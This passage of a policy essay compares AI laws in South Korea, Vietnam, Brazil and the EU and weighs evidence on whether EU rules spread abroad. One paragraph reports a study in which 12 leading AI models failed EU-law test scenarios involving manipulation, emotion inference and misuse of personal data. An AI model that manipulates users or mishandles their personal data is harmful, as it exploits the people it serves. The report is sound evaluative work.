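The Act leaves out much of the EU scheme. It bans no uses of AI, so a social-scoring system would be legal unless another Korean law forbade it, and it doesn't require outside assessment of any system. Companies only have to "endeavor" to assess how a high-impact system could affect fundamental rights, although FPF notes that public agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. Giving them priority is a clever way to deal with the prosperity objection, because a company that does the extra work may win customers, but it doesn't restrain a company that isn't interested in government contracts.

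The two laws differ most in their fines. The Korean maximum is 30 million won, which CEPA puts at about €21,000, though it is closer to €17,000 at the exchange rates Lee uses. The EU's maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion takes in the equivalent of the maximum Korean fine in about a minute. Lee considers the Korean fine too small to matter to most medium-sized and large companies.

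The fine might matter to a start-up with five employees. A flat maximum therefore puts the most pressure on the smallest companies, which is the opposite of what people who raise the prosperity objection want. Capping the fine at a percentage of turnover would avoid this.

A company can also break many of the rules without immediately risking a fine. FPF lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, and disobeying an order from the ministry. If a company launches a high-impact system without a risk management plan, officials must first notice, investigate and order it to comply. The company risks a fine only if it disobeys that order, and by then it may have been selling the system for months.

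The ministry has deferred even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except where AI causes serious social harm, such as a death or a human rights violation. Min, a privacy lawyer, writes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry's own documents on an earlier draft described the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min expects real oversight of AI in Korea to come from data protection law instead. The country's privacy regulator set some precedent for this in February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, when it announced a temporary halt to new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

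### Which systems are high-impact?

Companies have spent much of the Act's first year trying to find out what it requires. By September 2026 the government's help desk had received 461 online queries, as Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper ETNews. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117, about a quarter, were about whether a system was high-impact. This suggests that many companies couldn't work out the answer from the Act and the official guidelines. Companies with easy cases have no reason to ask, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of all systems are hard to classify.

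Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, described some of the hard cases at a seminar in Seoul, which Kim Dong-won (2026) covered for ZDNet Korea. Suppose a bank builds its own AI and uses it to screen loan applicants. The bank could argue that the duties for AI businesses don't apply to it because it provides loans, not AI. Applicants might then never learn that the bank had used AI to assess them. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule out this reading. The EU Act leaves less room for the argument, because it covers systems that a company builds and puts into service for its own use.

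It is also unclear whether Korea counts AI that sets insurance premiums or trades shares as high-impact. The EU's list explicitly covers pricing for life and health insurance. The same insurance pricing software could therefore be clearly high-risk in Germany and possibly unregulated in Korea, even though both countries have a category for dangerous uses.

Human involvement makes classification even harder. If an employee reads an AI's score for a job applicant and then makes the decision, somebody has to judge how much the score influenced that decision. Two companies could classify the same software differently because employees at one rely less on its scores.

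Many companies have not prepared. In a survey of 101 start-ups, only 2% said they had made a plan and were carrying it out. Lee treats the other 98% as unready, but some may have products that carry few or no obligations. The survey also did not cover how much preparation would cost.

On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the deferral of fines, which is due to end in January 2027. According to Kim Si-so (2026) in ETNews, the federation argued that the ministry had yet to finalise some of the detailed standards, including those for companies with high-impact AI. One developer feared having to build a system to provisional standards and then rebuild it when they changed. The complaint is fair, and the EU postponed its own high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. But if every government waits for complete standards before it imposes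 penalties, companies can prolong the deferral by continuing to say that the standards are unclear.

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act in six weeks of the summer of 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) of the news site iNews24. One would let the government designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would classify software that assigns work and manages staff as high-impact, which would bring the Act's high-impact class closer to the EU's list. Others would relax the labelling rules.

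South Korea's government seems less keen to tighten the law. In November it decided to rely on the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. A month later, a study group set up by the science ministry was preparing to keep regulation of general-purpose AI minimal, according to Park Jong-jin (2026) in ETNews.

### Vietnam: an official list and national control

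Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Officials drafted it in three months, drawing on the EU Act. One of them said the law was safer than South Korea's and would promote development as strongly as Japan's approach.

Vietnam's law sorts permitted AI systems into three risk levels, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *A Closer Look at Vietnam's New AI Law* (2026). High-risk systems may significantly harm life, health, people's rights or the interests of the state. Medium-risk systems may confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. Everything else is low-risk. Bans are separate from these levels, and the law exempts activities exclusively for defence, security or cryptography.

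Providers in Vietnam classify their own systems, but a system counts as high-risk only if it appears on a list that the prime minister issues. Without the list, such a broad definition of high risk would let a company in a hurry justify a lower level. The list has 46 entries and took effect on 15 August 2026, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026). The entries include surgical robots, systems that rank students and systems that automatically decide who gets credit, as Le Courrier du Vietnam (2026) reports in *Publication de la liste des 46 systèmes d'IA à haut risque*.

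A list like this is easier to apply than Korea's test of significant impact. The government plans to update the list every year. That lets officials respond to new dangers, but a company starting a two-year project can't be sure which risk level its finished product will fall under.

Before deploying a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a file explaining the classification and notify the science ministry. High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment before anyone uses them, and again after any significant change. An outside body must assess some of these systems, while providers can assess the rest themselves. On paper, these checks are much tougher than Korea's.

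Vietnam's rules can be tougher than the EU's. In the EU, a shop's parcel-tracking chatbot mainly has to disclose that it is a machine. In Vietnam, the same chatbot could be classed as medium-risk, and its supplier would then have to write a file and notify the ministry before launch. That could be a real nuisance for a small company with a harmless product.

Local companies have complained that the high-risk criteria could delay their products and overwhelm start-ups with paperwork. Nguyen Duc Lam of the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi told Le that they should also consider the help on offer. The law provides for a development fund, training and national computing infrastructure, and AI companies can get the most generous incentives available under current rules, according to VietnamPlus, the website of the state news agency. The government is therefore trying to compensate companies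 for some of the burden it imposes, but the money may not reach those with the largest compliance costs.

Existing systems in Vietnam have 12 to 18 months to comply. If the period runs from the day the law took effect, it will end between March and September 2027. As in the EU, the grace period gives companies a reason to launch before the duties begin. It also means there is little evidence yet from Vietnam on how the rules change what companies deploy.

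Vietnam's second aim is digital sovereignty, or national control over the technology and data it depends on. Communist Party leaders want the country to reach high-income status by 2045, and they see technology as a main way to get there. The law offers special support to organisations that master core AI technologies, and public bodies must give priority to Vietnamese AI products when they buy. A foreign company may therefore comply with every safety rule and still lose a public contract to a local rival.

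Sovereignty also shapes Vietnam's bans, which cover deepfakes that deceive or manipulate people and forged material that threatens national security or public order. Lawyers whom Le quotes say this wording is deliberately broader than the EU's list and gives officials extensive powers. In December 2025, before the AI law took effect, a Vietnamese court sentenced a Berlin-based journalist in his absence to 17 years in prison for posting material against the government, and the indictment cited deepfakes of its leaders. The EU and Vietnam both have a category of prohibited AI, but they define it using very different ideas of harm.

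The penalties are harder to compare. In Vietnam, violators can face administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution, depending on how serious the case is, and must pay for the damage they cause. Prosecution could frighten a manager in Hanoi far more than a Korean fine would. It is less of a threat to a company with no staff in Vietnam, although foreign providers of high-risk systems need a local contact point and, for systems that require outside certification, an office or an authorised representative.

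### Brazil: categories without a law

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The bill would divide AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, a structure that closely follows the EU's. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, also has to vote on the bill before it can become law, although some articles from 2026 already describe it as one.

Senators weakened the bill before they passed it, for example by taking social networks' algorithms for recommending posts off the high-risk list. CEPA attributes the softening of some high-risk provisions to pressure from industry.

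In the Chamber, the president and the member responsible for the bill agreed on a final report on 19 May 2026 and a vote on 27 May, but neither happened. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching elections. In June the Chamber's president was still waiting for an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

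Brazil's AI bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026), and news outlets had reported no vote on it by early December. The Chamber did pass a bill on large technology companies at that time, but that bill concerns competition (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026).

Brazil's bill also covers matters unrelated to risk categories, such as making AI developers pay copyright holders, so fears about growth do not explain the whole delay. When a government copies the EU's categories, it usually adds rules of its own, and a dispute over any of those rules can delay the whole bill.

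Brazilian regulators have written rules for the industries they oversee. The Federal Council of Medicine's resolution, which was due to take effect on 26 August 2026, leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to doctors and forbids AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. This may limit one use of AI in hospitals more firmly than a general risk category would. The telecoms regulator has adopted binding principles for AI, and the data protection authority is supervising three companies' tests of new systems.

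These rules suit a country that wants to regulate only where it sees a problem. But a foreign developer would have to learn a different set for each industry, and the rules don't require frontier model developers to assess catastrophic risks.

### Countries that left the categories alone

Few other governments have copied the EU. Before the Korean and Vietnamese laws took effect, CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. It also found that Peru had passed two laws that resembled the EU's but lacked strong oversight. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but its close ties to the EU's single market make it a special case. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Singapore have preferred lighter or more specific rules.

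Costs are only part of the explanation. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, considers the Act too complicated to copy because it combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg point out that the EU moved ahead of international work on AI at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, so other governments had alternatives. Many also expect AI to do more good than harm, which was less true of the privacy and competition problems that earlier EU laws addressed.

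India and Japan both chose not to legislate EU-style categories. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and contains no risk tiers or fines. The government can investigate problems and advise companies. India's IT ministry published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and it saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. Rules on matters such as privacy and fraud still apply to AI in both countries, but a company that wants to avoid a conformity assessment can launch in either of these large markets first.

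### Shared words or a shared standard?

The laws now in force have more in common in their labels than in their duties, checks or penalties:

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | High-risk | High-impact | High-risk, if on the official list |
| Bans | Nine specific practices | None in the Act | Broad, outside the three levels |
| Check before release | Usually by the provider | Company decides whether it is high-impact | Conformity assessment by the provider or an outside body |
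| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 30 million won | Administrative or criminal |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Not used in the three levels |

The EU and Vietnam both list programs that automatically decide who gets a loan as high-risk, and Korea treats loan screening as a sensitive use. Although these categories agree, the legal consequences would differ if a company launched such a program in December 2026 without testing it. In the EU, the high-risk duties would not yet apply. Korean officials would normally investigate or impose a fine only if the program caused serious harm. Vietnam's law requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use, though its timetable for compliance may give some systems longer. Brazil would have no general AI law in force.

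A company in a hurry to deploy a model would pay much more attention to these differences than to the shared label. Countries that copy the categories without comparable checks or penalties therefore share only the wording, and South Korea is the clearest example. Vietnam has copied more of the substance, but nobody can tell from the text of a new law how strictly officials will enforce it. Even strict enforcement in Vietnam would not stop a company from launching a model in South Korea or Brazil.

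Shared definitions could still help if companies were in an assurance game, where each wants to test its systems and fears only being the only one to do so. But a Korean start-up that saw the survey would learn that almost none of its peers had a plan to comply with the law. If companies expect each other to ignore the law, it gives them no reason to slow down, however carefully it defines high-impact AI.

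A country's definition of a risk category may become more useful later, because its parliament can raise the fine or require an outside check without starting again. Lee recommends that South Korea introduce higher penalties in stages instead of extending the deferral again. Such changes would probably meet the same objections about growth, and so far both the EU and South Korea have found it easier to postpone obligations than to enforce them.

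A fuller standard might answer the prosperity objection better than a partial one. If countries accepted each other's assessments, a company in Seoul could test a hiring tool once and sell it in Paris and Hanoi, so the testing cost per customer would fall most for companies with small home markets. Giving the tool the same label in all three cities would not be enough for this, because each government would have to trust the others' checks.

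## Companies outside Europe that follow the EU rules

EU rules can affect products sold in other countries even if no government there copies those rules. Suppose a company sells the same software in Paris, Seoul and São Paulo, and EU law requires it to make the software safer. If a second version would be expensive, the company may sell the safer one everywhere. Customers in Seoul and São Paulo would get protections that their own laws don't require. If enough companies did this, the world would have something close to a common standard without a treaty.

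Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her argument, she describes two forms. The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere. The de jure effect occurs when other states copy the rules, as South Korea and Vietnam partly did. Bradford expects the de facto effect to encourage the de jure effect, because a company that already meets EU standards wants its domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

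Her theory challenges the fear of a race to the bottom. She points out that few businesses moved to countries with weak pollution rules or low corporate taxes, although critics of globalisation had expected many to. She argues that, under the right conditions, the strictest large regulator sets the rules for everyone.

### The five conditions

For companies outside Europe to follow the EU's rules, the EU's market must be large enough that they would rather comply than leave. The EU also needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Its rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, so that a product that meets them is likely to be legal there too.

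The fourth condition is that the target of the rules must be inelastic, by which Bradford means that it can't easily move. Investors can move money out of Europe to avoid a rule, but European consumers stay where they are. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* instead uses the term to mean that regulation does not greatly change demand for the product.

Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning that a company can't keep different standards in different markets or that doing so isn't worth the expense. The obstacle may be legal, technical or economic.

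The last condition, non-divisibility, is decisive for AI because it explains why a company would follow the EU rules even in places where it doesn't have to. The other conditions mostly explain why it would follow them in Europe. A company will usually keep a single version if a second would cost more than following the EU rules outside Europe, including any sales lost as a result.

A developer of hiring software has little reason to follow the EU rules outside Europe if it already builds a separate system for each employer. Suppose it builds 40 systems, each using one employer's own records and language, and ten of the employers are in the EU. If the high-risk duties cost €20,000 per system, extending them to the other 30 would cost €600,000. Limiting them to the EU employers would cost almost nothing, because the systems are already separate.

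A company that serves one model to the whole world would find it harder to make a separate version for Europe. Suppose EU rules led a developer to change how it trains the model, and the change cost it €5 million in sales outside Europe. If training a second model cost €100 million, the developer would use the safer one everywhere. But if the rules only required a filter on the finished model, and the developer could switch the filter off outside Europe for €1 million, it would probably do so.

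| Condition | Hiring software built for each employer | One model served worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Yes, for developers that sell across borders | Yes |
| Regulatory capacity | Unproven, as the duties start in December 2027 | Some, as the EU has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| Strict rules | Yes, compared with most countries | Yes, though developers need no approval before release |
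| Target that can't move | Yes, European employers and applicants | Yes, European users, wherever the developer trains the model |
| Expensive to divide | No | Training, yes; filters, features and release dates, no |

Release dates are especially easy to vary by region, since a developer can sell the same model everywhere but launch it in the United States months before Europe. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of advanced language models in Europe, according to a Centre for the Governance of AI study reported by Euronews (2026). The Brussels effect could therefore make a model safer worldwide without delaying its first launch.

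### What forecasters expected

While the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected both forms of the effect for parts of the law. They thought companies were most likely to apply the rules abroad for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric systems. They considered this less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

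Their forecast depends heavily on how early in development a company has to split its product in two. If the split comes early, which they call "early forking", the company has to maintain two sets of technology side by side. They also thought the effect might reach foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, because a developer might want its customers' products to satisfy EU requirements by default.

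Alex Engler expected the rules to have less effect outside Europe. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, he contrasted LinkedIn with hiring software made for individual employers. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a single network of users across many countries, so its owner would find it hard to follow EU rules for only some users. A developer of separate hiring systems could ignore the rules outside Europe. It might still keep records of every system's performance, since it could reuse the code, but it would probably skip expensive work such as careful data cleaning and human oversight.

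Engler also expected most websites to tell visitors in every country when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is easy. His examples suggest that the Brussels effect may not slow a race much, because the duties that spread most readily are the easy ones, which are the least likely to delay a launch. Months of testing could delay one, but testing is expensive, so companies have a reason to test only the products they sell in Europe if they can. The main exception is a test of a model that the company sells everywhere, since the results apply wherever people use it.

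The two forecasts agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the effect would be strong for some regulated products and weak for software that companies adapt to local customers. Engler added that the EU would not write the product rules alone, because foreign manufacturers and governments influence the international bodies that help set technical standards.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, raised a different concern, that the Act would probably spread but in a form that undercut its own aims. The EU wants to protect fundamental rights, yet the Act borrows its methods from product safety law. Those methods work reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but badly for many small intrusions on privacy that become serious only in combination. Countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness, which the EU might then find harder to correct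 through a treaty.

By 2025, some scholars doubted that the EU would set the world's rules. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, concluded that the EU's approach was neither unavoidable nor a gold standard. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expected regulators to learn from each other, with the EU borrowing ideas as well as supplying them. He noted that it was too early to test the forecasts against companies' actions.

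### How many companies cite the Act?

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the first large count, covers 2,972 companies around the world. The foundation is the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, and UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture.

The researchers sampled more companies from industries where AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights. Within each industry, they favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. They aimed for about 60% of the companies to be from developed markets, and they let investors nominate companies. They had planned to include 3,000 companies but dropped the few that published too little information.

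A language model then read the companies' annual reports, policies and websites. It answered a questionnaire item only where a document clearly gave the answer. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct their entries or add to them.

Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited the American standards agency's risk framework. A further analysis by the foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the Act were outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). That analysis covered 2,973 companies, one more than the original report.

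| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | – | 2,973 |
| Follow a formal AI framework | 13% of the sample | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% of those with a framework | 205 |
| Cite the Act and are based outside the EU | 47% of those citing the Act | 96 |

The headline figure of 47% therefore represents about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample. The original report supports this calculation, although it says only that "nearly half" of the companies citing the Act operate outside the EU. One page gives the share of companies with a framework as 28.7% instead of 13%, which must be a mistake, because the same page says that nearly nine in ten have none. Somebody probably copied the 28.7% from another part of the report, where it answers a different question.

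The 47% also overstates the Act's influence abroad, because most companies in the sample are outside Europe. The report's sample includes 676 companies in Europe excluding Britain, some of them in non-EU countries such as Switzerland. About 109 EU companies cite the Act, which is at least 16% of the EU companies in the sample, compared with at most about 4% of those outside the EU.

Even the 96 companies are not clear examples of the Brussels effect. Many of them probably have a legal obligation to follow the Act, although Euronews described them as having none. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. An American company that cites the Act may only be preparing to sell in Germany. It would be an example of the Brussels effect if it also followed the rules for customers in Texas, and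 the count doesn't show how many companies do that.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that more companies following the EU rules come from the United States than from any other country outside the EU. The article treats this as a sign that the Act is becoming a global reference point. But many American companies sell in Europe, so they would have reason to cite the Act even if they ignored it at home. The article also notes that some American companies made separate versions of their products for Europe in response to earlier EU digital laws.

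The count could be too low, because the researchers recorded only explicit statements, and a company may follow the Act everywhere without mentioning it in public. But they concentrated on large companies, which are more likely to have staff who write AI policies. A sample of ordinary businesses would probably contain fewer that cite the Act.

### Does citing the Act change a product?

A company can cite the Act without changing any of its products. This was especially easy in 2026, because the duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

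The foundation's other figures suggest that companies often announce plans for AI without reporting the work needed to control it. In the sample, 43.7% of companies publicly described an AI strategy, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. 7% reported assessing how AI affected human rights, and 72% reported no impact assessment of any kind. Only 2.7% said they kept a formal register of their AI models. Without one, a large company may struggle to know which systems need checking.

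These percentages describe the whole sample, so they don't prove that the companies citing the Act are careless. About 369 companies reported a policy on human oversight and 205 cited the Act, so all 205 could have such a policy. Some of those 205 may also have no high-risk systems and therefore not need one under the Act.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, assessed 200 technology companies and found that 38 had committed to a regional or international AI framework. None of the 200, including those 38, could show that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights assessment of its AI systems.

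Many large companies also do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, using a language model to sort the passages and people to check the results. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that the figure for the top 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

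Almost no company mentioned racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although experts ranked it among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend. If companies were using the EU's rules for the most capable models as a worldwide guide, one might expect them to say more about such risks.

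A company's failure to mention a risk is only weak evidence that it isn't managing that risk. It may be doing so privately, and the Act doesn't require companies to publish a list of the risks they face. The sample also excludes several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

Governments can change companies' behavior by requiring them to make public statements. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies required to report their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Outsiders could judge those companies by comparable figures, but they may learn almost nothing about a company's products from a voluntary reference to the AI Act.

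Testing the products is more informative. In June 2026 the nonprofit Aithos published tests of 12 leading AI models in ten scenarios based on the AI Act and EU data protection law, including manipulation, inferring people's emotions and misusing personal data. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that all 12 failed core checks and that some broke the law in up to 93% of the scenarios tested. Companies that build on these models might add their own safeguards, so the failures don't mean that every product is illegal. But they are a reason to doubt that developers make their models comply with EU law by default, in Europe or anywhere else.

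### What websites did after the GDPR

The evidence is much better for an earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what organisations can do with personal data, and its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Researchers can observe part of its effect directly by recording which outside companies a website contacts when someone opens a page.

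Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after, and separated them by location and audience. The GDPR covers websites based in the EU and foreign websites that serve people there. It does not cover a website outside the EU whose visitors are all outside the EU, such as a local newspaper in Ohio that only Americans read. Changes in websites like this would suggest a Brussels effect.

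Websites outside the law's reach also cut their contacts with outside technology companies when the GDPR took effect. Total contacts soon resumed their long-term growth, but the use of third-party cookies stayed lower. Such cookies are small files that outside companies, such as advertisers, can use to recognise the same person on different websites.

The GDPR's effect was less than half as large outside the EU. The number of third-party companies placing cookies fell by 12.8% on EU websites and 5.5% on others, according to a summary on the economics website VoxEU.

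The reason foreign websites changed is uncertain. Peukert and colleagues note that companies outside the EU often didn't know whether the law applied to them, so some may have complied to be safe. That would still be an effect of EU law, but it could fade once lawyers worked out who was exempt. Six months is too short to show whether the change lasted.

*Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) followed news and media websites in the United States and the EU. Websites in both places initially reduced tracking, but tracking on the EU websites rose again several months later. If websites that had to obey the EU's privacy law did not keep tracking low, it would be optimistic to expect it of websites that had a choice.

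Some studies can't detect a Brussels effect because of their design. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026), in *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, compared 294 publishers, some subject to the law and some not. This method assumes the law didn't affect the second group, so if those publishers also reduced tracking because of the GDPR, the comparison understates the law's effect. With the cookie figures above, for example, it would give a fall of 7.3 percentage points in the EU instead of 12.8. An earlier draft by Lukic, Miller and Skiera, which used 718 websites, estimated that those complying with the law had about 12 tracking companies each, instead of the 13 they would otherwise have had.

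*Global Web, Local Privacy?*, from April 2026, examined 525 websites that were popular in all ten countries it covered. The websites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers on average for visits from EU countries than for visits from elsewhere. Only 28% showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, which the study calls a moderate Brussels effect.

The same websites already gave Europeans more privacy, so they could evidently have given it to everyone, but many chose not to. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* points out that a tracker connection doesn't prove that anyone kept the visitor's data. Still, so large a gap between visitors to the same websites is hard to explain unless companies were giving people different versions of their product depending on location.

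AI companies can divide many of their products in the same way. They know roughly where their users are, so they can turn a feature off in France and leave it on in Canada. A safety measure trained into a model is more likely to reach users everywhere, because removing it for some of them would be much harder than switching off a tracker.

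## Frontier models delayed or withheld in Europe, 2018–2026

Companies can also launch a product on different dates in different countries. AI developers often blame European rules for late launches, and researchers have now counted how often these happen.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each release in the EU and the UK with the US launch and records whether it came later or not at all. It then uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

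| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Delayed or withheld, Meta | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of its time | 71 days, web app only | None |

These percentages amount to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The total of about 67 is close to the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined, so GovAI probably counted a model twice if it was late in both places. Regulation seemed to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

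Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were delayed or withheld more than text-only models. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, came out in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The causes are less certain than the dates, and GovAI calls its attributions tentative. A company may have several reasons for a late launch and mention only one in public, and a company that wants weaker privacy rules has a motive to blame them. Unfinished products may therefore have contributed more to some of the 56 cases than the companies admitted.

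Meta also has a large influence on the total. If it made a quarter of the 375 releases, its 26% rate would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the other three companies would average only 6%. The 11% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how European rules affect AI companies in general.

The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, yet companies delayed or withheld more models in the EU. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement there and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Similar laws can evidently affect deployment differently, and the same may be true of a shared standard. Some of the extra delay may have come from confusion about the law, which clearer guidance could reduce without weakening privacy.

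GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. This is unsurprising because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late, so the new duties do not seem to have kept public models out of Europe while they carried no penalties.

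Delays had already been declining. GovAI suggests this was because companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, while regulators had clarified the privacy rules. In early 2026, however, some powerful models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. After American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, GovAI concluded that US national security policy might now restrict Europeans' access to frontier models more than regulation does.

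### Moving a release instead of preventing it

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic launched in 2024, shows that a regional delay may do little to slow a race. For 71 days, people in the EU couldn't use it through Anthropic's web app, although it was then the highest-ranked model. Americans could use it throughout, and so could developers in the EU, because Anthropic opened its API, which lets other companies build on a model, in both places at the same time.

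The delay therefore did not reduce the pressure on Anthropic's competitors. They could test Claude 3 Opus from the first day and were already losing customers to it in the largest market. A rival deciding whether to cut its own testing short would have gained almost no time from the web app's absence in Europe.

The delay slightly reduced use of the model. If a fifth of its users would have been in the EU and use had been steady, closing that market completely for 71 days would have cut worldwide use in the first year by about 4%. The true reduction was probably smaller, because the API was open. Europeans who used the web app also avoided any faults that Anthropic found and fixed during those weeks.

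Meta's 26% has the same limitation. GovAI measured delays against the American launch, so any model counted as late in Europe was already available in the United States. Models that Meta never released in the EU could still be used elsewhere. The figure shows that Meta often treated Europe differently, but it isn't evidence that Meta released fewer models worldwide.

### What release dates cannot show

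The same method would miss a rule that slowed a launch everywhere. Suppose EU law leads a company to spend two more months on tests, so it launches in both Paris and New York in June instead of April. GovAI's method would record no delay because the dates match. If the company instead launched in New York in April and in Paris in June, the method would record a delay, even though most of the world got the model as early as it would have without the law.

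A low rate of European delays could therefore mean that the rules have no effect, or that they have a large effect worldwide. GovAI didn't set out to distinguish between these possibilities, or to test whether companies made their models safer for everyone. Its study also ends two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports GovAI's warning that enforcement might create new barriers.

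The best evidence that regulation delayed a launch worldwide would be the company's own schedule from before it knew what the regulator would require. If that schedule gave April for every country and a later memo moved the launch to June because of tests under EU law, then the law caused the delay. Companies rarely publish such documents, but regulators can ask for them.

Safety is easier for outsiders to check. Researchers could send the same 1,000 dangerous requests from accounts in France and Texas before and after a rule takes effect. Suppose the model refused 80% of them in both places before the rule. If it refuses 95% in both places afterward, it became safer everywhere. If the rate rises to 95% only in France, the company probably added a filter only where it had to.

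To attribute a change to the EU, researchers would also need to compare models that its strictest rules cover with smaller ones that they don't. Suppose the average testing time rises from six weeks to ten for models above the EU compute threshold, and from five weeks to six for those below it. The increase is three weeks greater for the larger models, which may be due to something specific to large models. That might not be the EU, since California and New York ask for similar things from frontier developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the American think tank CSIS.

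### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves most of the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers whose models pose systemic risk. The copyright chapter includes a commitment to respect the signals websites use to keep out automated data collectors, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

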